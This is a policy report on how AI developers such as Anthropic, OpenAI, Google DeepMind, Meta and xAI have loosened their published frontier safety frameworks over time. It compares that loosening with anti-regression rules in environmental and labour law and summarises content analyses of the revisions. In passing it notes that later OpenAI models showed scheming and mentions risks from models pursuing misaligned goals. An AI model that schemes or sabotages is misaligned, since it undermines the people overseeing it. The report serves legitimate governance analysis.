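# Preventing Backsliding in AI Developers' Voluntary Safety Commitments: Lessons from Environmental and Labour Law

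## Safety frameworks and the parts of an anti-regression rule

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test its strongest models for catastrophic risk and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers began writing these documents on their own initiative, and they can rewrite them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced successive versions and found that about three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments loosened or removed them.

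Environmental and labour law have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Legislators, treaty negotiators and courts have made anti-regression rules, which forbid or restrict lowering an existing level of protection. For example, an anti-regression rule might stop a state from relaxing its pollution laws to attract a factory. Whether such a rule could hold an AI developer to its earlier promises depends first on what developers have promised.

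### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most start from capability thresholds, which describe what a model would need to be able to do to pose a severe risk. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Evaluations test how close a model is to a threshold. Safeguards are the protections the developer must have in place once a model reaches it. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model. Others guard against misuse by customers, for instance by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring what people ask of it. A framework may also require the developer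 to hold back the release or halt development if the safeguards are not ready.

By METR's count, all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve also describe how the developer will update the framework.

An if-then commitment ties thresholds to safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set it out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. In his example, a model could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a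 determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

It is hard to test whether the "if" condition has been met. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they built the weapon, but nobody can run it. Evaluators instead use stand-ins, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute or questions about biology. Because the stand-ins are easier than the real task, a developer can leave a buffer and apply the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near. A framework's strength therefore depends a good deal on its details, since a developer that changes the test or shrinks the buffer can postpone the safeguards without changing the headline promise.

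Karnofsky noted that regulators could enforce commitments of this form, though in 2024 most discussion concerned voluntary ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legal requirements.

### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a beta version in December, and Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, around the time of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

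AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to explain how they would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

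The deadline worked, at least in getting frameworks published. According to Zhu's dates, seven of the twelve frameworks appeared in February 2025, including xAI's, which was a draft. Of the twelve companies METR counts as having published frameworks, ten are among the sixteen original signatories. The other two are NVIDIA and Magic, a startup that builds coding models. IBM and Samsung have published documents that METR describes as similar but does not count.

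The Seoul text also allowed companies to retreat from their commitments. Their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they say so publicly and give their reasons. That clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs of commitments, including the one that contains the pledge not to deploy. The governments therefore asked a company that changed course to explain why, but not to maintain the level of protection it had reached.

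### What counts as weakening

A revision weakens a framework if it narrows, softens, removes or makes conditional a commitment in the earlier version. Zhu turned this idea into criteria that a second reader can apply. He compared versions commitment by commitment and counted a change as material if it altered any of these:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
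- the strength of the obligation, on a ladder from "must" and "will" down through "aim to" and "may" to "recommend"
- what the developer will disclose
- the consequence of a result

Zhu recorded a commitment as weakened when it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. In one small, clear case, Microsoft promised a discussion of possible improvements every six months in its 2025 framework, but at least every twelve months in the 2026 version.

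Breaking a commitment differs from revising it because the text stays the same while the developer's conduct falls short of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that many commitments are too vague to check, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has broken one. A developer that is about to miss a commitment can also avoid breaking it by revising it first.

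Developers also correct mistakes. Some corrections are trivial, such as when Google DeepMind replaced a file to fix the spelling of a contributor's name. Corrections are harder to assess when the supposed mistake is a judgement about risk. Magic, for example, reserved the right to raise its threshold if public evidence showed that more capable models could spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. A higher threshold makes the written commitment looser, and it would count as looser under Zhu's criteria. Whether it lowers protection depends on whether the old threshold was too cautious, and comparing the two texts cannot show that. A developer with commercial reasons for loosening a threshold can also claim that the old one was too cautious.

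Some commitments move to another document. Anthropic left its commitments on security audits out of version 3.0 of its policy, issued in February 2026, but a related promise remains in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anyone who compared only the old and new policies would wrongly record a removal. However, a commitment can also become weaker when it moves. In the old policy, Anthropic expected independent validation of risk assessments, an audit based on sampling, and periodic attacks by renowned outside testers. In the compliance framework, it promises regular testing and independent review in much more general terms. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions of the framework, so outsiders can read its changelog but cannot check it against those versions.

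### Seven parts, and one invented permit

In a hypothetical case, a regional environment agency permits a dye works to discharge up to 10 kilograms of copper a day into a river. Some years later the owner asks for 15, but a law forbids the agency to relax permits. The law needs seven parts before the agency can apply it, and each raises a question for safety frameworks too.

| Part | The dye works | A safety framework |
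| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | The 10 kg in the permit, or perhaps the 6 kg the works really discharges | The previous version, the strictest version so far, or actual practice? |
| Test for comparing old and new | Is 15 kg more than 10 kg? | Line by line, or the document as a whole? |
| Scope | Copper in the water, but not smoke or noise | Only thresholds and safeguards, or audits and reporting as well? |
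| Exceptions | The agency miscalculated the old limit; a flood wrecked the treatment plant | New evidence about a risk? Competitors with weaker safeguards? |
| Floor | No works on the river may discharge more than 20 kg, whatever its permit allows | Is there any public minimum? |
| Enforcer | A court, if the fishing club downstream sues | A regulator, a court, an investor, an employee? |
| Remedy | The court cancels the new limit and 10 kg applies again | The old text restored, a fine, a release put on hold? |

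The floor and the baseline are separate constraints. If an owner has accepted a permit limit of 10 kilograms, a discharge of 15 would still respect the floor of 20, and only the rule against relaxing permits prohibits it. An uncomfortable result is that this owner is now more tightly bound than a neighbour who held out for a limit of 20.

Most of the difficulty lies in comparing the old protection with the new one. Two copper limits are easy to compare because both are numbers in the same unit. If the new permit allows more copper but bans cadmium, it is harder to tell whether the river is better or worse protected. Environmental treaties have not solved this problem. Mitchell and Munro (2023), in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, examined clauses in which states promise not to weaken their environmental laws. Clauses in investment treaties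 typically require a complainant to show that a state relaxed a protection and did so to encourage investment. Mitchell and Munro concluded that non-regression clauses may leave open how to identify and measure a regression.

Safety frameworks are harder to compare than permits because they consist mostly of prose. By Zhu's count, Meta's 2026 revision weakened or removed eleven commitments, strengthened thirteen and added fifty-seven. Under a line-by-line test, the revision contains eleven regressions, but a judge who weighed the whole document might well find progress. xAI's older framework made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026 the company replaced that number with a general standard of acceptable risk, including a margin of security. Zhu recorded this as a weakening, and outsiders have certainly lost something they could check.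 But a model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would have passed the old test, so the new standard could be stricter if xAI applied it seriously.

A framework can also become less protective without being revised. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI's later models showed dangerous capabilities, such as scheming, that its December 2023 framework did not cover. A rule that only compares versions of a framework's text would miss this loss of protection, and a rule that made revision difficult could make it worse.

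### Whom the rule binds

In the invented case, the law binds the agency. The owner of the dye works did not write the permit and cannot change it alone. In real anti-regression rules, too, the addressee (the party the rule binds) is usually a state or a regulator. More than 150 states have accepted a non-regression clause in at least one investment agreement, according to Mitchell and Munro. Some of these agreements let another state bring a claim, some let a foreign investor claim compensation, and some allow no claim at all. Labour law binds private companies, but its anti-regression rules generally protect terms that a contract or statute has already made binding, such as pension benefits an employee has earned.

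A safety framework fits neither pattern, because it is a private text and the company that wrote it also decides how to change it. None of the update clauses that METR collected in December 2025 gives anyone outside the company a veto. OpenAI described its framework as "a living document". At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that the company created. Microsoft had its own chief responsible AI officer review updates, and warned that scientific advances might "remove the need for existing requirements". Anthropic changed its framework in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

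Borrowing from environmental or labour law therefore requires someone first to make the developer's promise binding, or to find a public body to bind instead. California's Senate Bill 53 goes part of the way. It requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish, but lets them change it if they publish the new version with a justification.

There are four main ways to respond to developers weakening their safety commitments. The first is to lock the commitments, so that a developer could lower them only on narrow grounds or not at all. The second is to let developers revise them freely, because knowledge of the risks changes quickly and a company that can never withdraw a promise may promise less. The third, proposed by Zhu, is to have developers publicly list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. They could still weaken a commitment,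 but not unnoticed. The fourth is a public minimum standard that rises over time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the beginnings of one, since its signatories commit to keeping their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art".

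## Content analyses: how much safety frameworks have weakened

The choice among these four responses depends partly on how often developers weaken their commitments and whether outsiders can tell. Zhu has the most detailed figures on both. Two other groups graded whole frameworks instead of tracking individual commitments, and reached broadly similar conclusions about the direction of change.

### Tracing 710 commitments

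Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. He also collected nine related documents and each developer's account of each revision, such as a changelog, a blog post or a redline (a copy of the new text with every edit marked).

Seven of the twelve developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Between them they made nineteen revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of these. For each commitment in the older version, he recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or had moved it to a companion document or a section of non-binding recommendations. He then searched the newer version for commitments that had no counterpart in the older one and recorded them as additions. This produced 710 entries, each with the wording from both versions and a reason for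 the decision.

Zhu left out seven revisions. Six are Anthropic's, and Anthropic published redlines for five of those. Zhu was mainly interested in undisclosed changes, and a redline discloses every edit. But a redlined revision can still weaken the policy, so his counts miss any weakening in those five. He did trace one of them as a check and found that, from version 3.0 to 3.1, Anthropic kept 56 of 61 commitments, weakened four and added one.

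### More loosening than tightening

In the twelve traced revisions, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75%. This share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer is left out, so no single company accounts for the result. The strict and lenient columns in the table show how much of each revision the developer failed to disclose, by two standards explained below.

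| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate | Lenient silent rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
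| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no account | no account |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account | no account |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | no account | no account |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account | no account |

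The 75% is a share of only the commitments that changed. The older versions contained 536 commitments, counting a commitment once for each revision it went through. Developers loosened about 43% of these, tightened about 14%, and left about 43% the same in substance.

Three revisions go against the trend. Google DeepMind weakened only 6 of the 16 commitments it changed between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company began tracking some risks before they reach its main thresholds and adopted a higher security standard against misuse. Meta weakened 11 of the 24 commitments it changed. xAI changed four existing commitments between August and December 2025 and strengthened three of them.

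The 75% figure also excludes 173 additions. If every addition counted as a gain, gains would slightly outnumber losses, by roughly 250 to 230. But 57 of the additions came from Meta, and without Meta, losses outnumber gains by 219 to about 180. The count of Naver's additions is also probably too high, because only a summary of its 2024 framework is public in English, so some commitments that look new may not be.

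Neither tally measures how much protection was lost, because Zhu gives every commitment the same weight. Microsoft's switch from six-monthly to yearly discussions of its framework counts for as much as Meta's decision to replace "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. The figures are still good evidence that developers usually loosen the commitments they change. Leaving out the 54 changes that went in both directions, which Zhu counts as weakenings, only lowers the share of weakenings to 70%.

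### How much developers disclosed

Zhu coded each material change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. He coded it as partially announced if the account named the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but left out the direction or substance of the change, and as silent if the account did not mention even the general area.

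Microsoft only partly announced its move to less frequent discussions. Its changelog lists "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which shows that the schedule changed but not that Microsoft had halved the minimum number of discussions.

Zhu calculates two silent revision rates, which differ in how they treat partial announcements:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

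Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Additions count as material changes here. For example, Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0. Zhu coded 28 as announced, 31 as partially announced and 27 as silent. The strict rate is (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%. The 27 silent changes included the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

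Developers made 392 material changes across the eight revisions for which they published an account of what changed. They announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 64% if partially announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 30% if they are not (the lenient rate). xAI published no account of its four revisions, so Zhu calculated no rate for it. This exclusion favours the industry, because counting all 88 of xAI's changes as unannounced would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

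The rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework. If a developer rewrites a section containing five commitments and describes the rewrite in general terms, that may count as five undisclosed changes, or as only one if changes are counted by section. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Longer accounts did not reliably disclose more. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long but fully identifies only a third of the changes. OpenAI's, with twelve numbered items, is about a seventh as long and fully identifies a somewhat larger share. The strict rate averaged 61% for developers that published lists of changes and 70% for those that described the revision in prose, but with only eight revisions, this gap could easily be due to chance.

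These rates exclude edits that developers made without changing the version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced this way. Most of the edits were trivial, such as changes to punctuation. But when Meta replaced its 2025 file, it narrowed the scope of the whole framework, which no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

### Whether developers hide bad news

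Developers were less open about loosening commitments than about tightening them. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings were silent (70%), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). In the starkest case, Google DeepMind's version 3.0, none of the 17 weakenings Zhu found was fully announced. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) called the framework "our most comprehensive approach yet" and began its list of updates with a new category of risk, harmful manipulation. It also said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but did not mention deleting a numerical benchmark from one of them.

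On the lenient reading, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, so the difference almost disappears. Developers mention the general area of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they are less likely to give the direction or substance of a weakening. The difference therefore looks more like vagueness about weakenings than omission of them.

The statistical evidence for the strict difference is also weaker than Zhu's p-value of 0.022 suggests. The test treats each change as independent, but changes in one revision share the same account and the same writers, and Zhu himself gives little weight to this kind of test when he compares lists with prose. A more persuasive finding is that weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of eight revisions. But if direction made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would still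 occur about 7% of the time, and several of the revisions contain only two or four strengthenings.

Zhu considers two explanations. The people who write a changelog may record a revision by theme, as they understood it, and lose track of individual commitments. This would explain why so many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings are left out more often. Alternatively, organisations may advertise the safeguards they add and not mention the ones they loosen. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits the pattern better, though he doesn't infer that anyone intended to conceal anything. The writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

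### How reliable the coding is

Language models did most of the coding. A Claude model first coded all 710 entries. Zhu then judged 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after spot-checking 45 and correcting one. He had the model repeat the coding three times and re-examined the 249 entries on which any run disagreed with his codes. He also had new instances of the model recode those entries without seeing the earlier answers. Two different Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries.

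Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two models in the final check agreed with Zhu at 0.92 on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker. They reached only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

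In the re-examination, the share of weakenings fell only from 77% to 75%, and the strict rate from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu decided that many changes he had called silent were partially announced. The models in the final check mostly agreed with him about which changes were wholly silent, but the lenient rate deserves less weight than the other two results because it changed so much.

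No second person coded the documents independently. Zhu wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes, and the models that checked his work applied his rules. They could therefore miss the same errors he did, and possibly others. Anthropic, whose framework is among those studied, made all of the models. There is also nothing to compare the results with. Nobody has calculated the strict rate for, say, the safety policies of airlines or chemical companies, so it is hard to tell how bad 64% is.

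### The case for an enumeration duty

Zhu uses the term "enumeration duty" for a requirement to list every material change to a framework, and say whether each strengthens or weakens it, so that readers can check the list against the text. The justification required by California and the EU code of practice's changelog of how and why a framework changed can be less detailed. A developer can satisfy either with a general statement, such as that it has made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive, without identifying which safeguards it has removed.

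His main practical argument is that auditors compare a developer's conduct with its current framework, so if the developer has dropped a commitment without saying so, they will take the weaker version as the baseline and find nothing wrong. The EU's AI Office, which receives the updated frameworks, could already calculate the silent revision rate for every company that has signed the code.

Zhu also points to evidence that general accounts aren't enough and that existing duties haven't solved the problem. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, and Zhu doesn't claim that they do.

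Anthropic's practice suggests that the duty is feasible. METR's *Published company policies*, an archive of the frameworks, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy up to 3.4. Anthropic published redlines for five of the eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, which had the most material changes of any revision Zhu traced. In the redlined revision that Zhu checked, the redline marked all five material changes, while the two prose accounts published with it left two undisclosed on the strict reading.

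The proposal has some weak points. Developers that published more separate items tended to have lower silent rates, but the correlation falls from −0.58 to −0.13 after controlling for the number of changes each had to report. Zhu also writes that a redline would automatically satisfy the duty. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement to state the direction, which neither Anthropic's redline nor its prose accounts gave for two of the five changes. He acknowledges that companies could mark hundreds of edits and leave readers to find the few that matter.

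A developer would also have to decide which changes are material, and might be tempted to decide in its own favour. But Zhu's definition of materiality seems clear enough for a regulator to apply, since the two models in the final check almost always agreed with him about which changes were material (0.94 and 1.00).

### Two other assessments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measures how much each developer promises in its framework, not how the framework has changed. Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

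xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the project, so the team could see how the revisions affected the scores. It lists seven changes, all of which lowered at least one score. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places, for instance, and Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". The team found no clear justification for such changes. But its list contains only losses. For the same two revisions, Zhu found 34 weakenings and 17 strengthenings, so the overall direction was the same but the picture was less bleak.

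The third assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies had published no framework and received a D− or an F. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if they approached dangerous thresholds. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

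These grades rely more openly on judgement than the other two assessments do. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the average of their grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the severity of the grades, but it matters less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the texts.

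The index and Zhu's counts seem to conflict on Meta, whose revision was one of his three exceptions. The Future of Life Institute listed Meta among the companies that had retreated, although Meta's overall rank rose from sixth to fourth. Both descriptions can be right, because Meta added a lot of detail but also loosened its commitment not to release high-risk models. The reviewers evidently gave that loosening more weight than a simple count would.

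Anthropic had the highest-rated framework in both assessments, even though 93% of the existing commitments it changed in version 3.0 were weakened, removed or relocated. A developer that promised a great deal has more to take back, and may still promise more than its competitors afterwards. However, Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, so their result does not show how version 3.0 would fare on the same criteria.

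All three assessments describe a shift towards looser wording at leading developers and point to some of the same features. Numerical thresholds are rare, and developers have removed some of those that existed. Developers have also adopted competitor clauses, which let them lower safeguards, or not raise them, if rivals have weaker ones. The assessments are not fully independent, though. Zhu used examples from Stelling and colleagues to calibrate his coding, and the Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own panel did the grading.

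### Why weaker text doesn't prove weaker practice

Zhu read only frameworks and developers' accounts of them, so he could not tell whether a company that deleted a promise to run a test had stopped running it, or whether a company that kept the promise was running the test. Stelling and colleagues had the same problem, and noted that a company might improve its internal procedures while simplifying its public documents. The Future of Life Institute did look at some conduct, such as whether companies let outsiders test their models before release, but it relied mostly on public information and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

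The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, an online tracker that records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, as well as apparent violations. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sorts the project's recent cases into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. The example of ignoring them is xAI, whose case would not have shown up in a comparison of framework versions. A week after adopting its limit of 50% dishonesty on the MASK test, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

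The tracker is useful for finding individual episodes, and researchers could search its log of edits for revisions that developers never labelled as such. It is less suited to measuring a trend. Gallagher describes cases where something appears to have gone wrong but does not count the commitments that companies kept. Zhu notes that the project has not defined a measure or tested the reliability of its judgements.

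Showing that practice had deteriorated would require information from inside the companies about which tests they ran before each release, what the results were, and which safeguards were working at the time. Stelling and colleagues concluded that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that has sound practices but documents little from one that makes detailed commitments but follows them poorly.

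## Case reports: what developers changed and why

The counts show that developers usually loosen the commitments they change, but not why. Some revisions replaced rules that had proved unworkable, while others came shortly before a commitment would have become expensive to keep.

### Anthropic's revisions from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy more often than any other developer has revised its framework. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions on its website and summarises most of the changes.

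| Version | Date | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible rules, with more time between evaluations |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider |
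| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

METR's archive also lists a version 3.4, the latest.

Anthropic had committed to evaluating its models every three months, but it finished the most recent round three days late. Version 2.0 of its policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushed teams are worse at elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the old policy's safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Its techniques could not predict capabilities well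 enough to set such a margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates, as the new policy acknowledged.

Both explanations are believable, and Anthropic reported the lapses itself, saying they had posed minimal risk. But each time it changed the rule to match its practice, and it permanently lengthened the interval in response to a three-day delay.

The May 2025 revision changed a single footnote. It concerned the Security Standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of the levels into which Anthropic grouped its safeguards, which protects the weights of more dangerous models from theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, meaning very skilled people who already have access to the company's systems and work for a government or under its control. The revised footnote excluded all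 sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer promised that the standard would stop a skilled employee acting alone.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision" in its summary and referred readers to the changelog for details. The edit is short, but it matters a good deal if employees are among the people most likely to steal the model weights. Anthropic also made the change in the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, so the company narrowed the standard just as the standard began to apply. However, its non-binding security plans of October 2024 included an insider threat programme and required several people to authorise access to the weights. If Anthropic carried out those plans, its practice may have been better than the new commitment required.

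### Version 3.0 and the end of the implied pause

Until version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood the risks better. The policy implied that Anthropic would have to pause training and release of a model until it could put the required safeguards in place.

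In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) divided its mitigations into two lists. The first contains what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second describes what the whole industry would have to do to manage the risks of advanced AI adequately. Anthropic moved the stronger level of security for model weights to the second list, so it now recommends that level for the whole industry but does not promise to reach it alone.

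The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic will grade its progress publicly, but it does not regard the goals as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how a model's capabilities, the threats it poses and the safeguards in place fit together. They must also address any gap between Anthropic's own measures and its recommendations for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a report and publish their assessment, although no Anthropic model met the conditions for this when version 3.0 came out.

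Anthropic's first reason for the rewrite was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but its results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

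Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Governments have moved slowly, and the company complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate". Finally, it doubted that one company could meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. It cited a report on securing model weights in which RAND, a research organisation, described meeting its own highest standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

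Anthropic could instead have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's intended spirit. Weak definitions would have preserved the promise on paper while removing most of its content, and outsiders would have found the change much harder to notice. Version 3.0 was more honest in this respect, although the announcement left out many of the smaller changes.

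The timing of the change reflects less well on Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned the ability to automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and how it had mitigated them. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Still, it acknowledged that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels, where the old commitments would have become most demanding.

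### Whether one company should pause alone

The main defence of version 3.0 is that safety is a collective-action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, careless rivals may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, has made this argument. A second argument is that if declaring a threshold crossed triggers a pause, the people at the company who decide have a strong reason not to declare it.

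Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous evidence makes the incentive argument more convincing. When test results are unclear, someone has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a rigid rule puts commercial pressure on that judgement. Anthropic says it took a precautionary approach in such cases and applied the safeguards. But a company could also deal with the problem by keeping the consequence of crossing the threshold and letting an outside evaluator decide whether a model has crossed it.

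Dropping the consequence also removes a source of pressure on Anthropic's own staff, which the company counts as one of the old policy's successes. To meet the ASL-3 standard, for instance, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, which are systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will create similar pressure without binding anyone. By April 2026 it had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals only required starting projects and writing a report, so meeting them is weak evidence that public targets would work when a safeguard is expensive.

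The collective-action argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's belief in a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices lead others to match them. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Developers do copy each other. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that its new capability and safeguards reports paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. If a company's good example can lead others to improve their practices, its retreat might lead them to weaken those practices. One reviewer on the Future of Life Institute's panel said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the board.

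How much these arguments matter depends on how firm the original promise was. Since version 1.0, an escape clause had said that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 contained a broader clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

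Anthropic had therefore not promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. But it could use the escape clauses only after finding that a specific situation had arisen. Until then, pausing remained the default, which Version 3.0 removed.

### OpenAI's version of April 2025

OpenAI replaced its December 2023 beta with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. It said its models were close to posing severe risks, so it now had to plan safeguards as well as measure capabilities. It also said it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. These reasons explain the new structure reasonably well, but they explain less of what OpenAI removed.

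| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Nothing above "medium" risk | Highly capable models allowed once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks |
| Persuasion | A tracked risk with its own thresholds | Handled outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Tracked | A research category with no High or Critical threshold |
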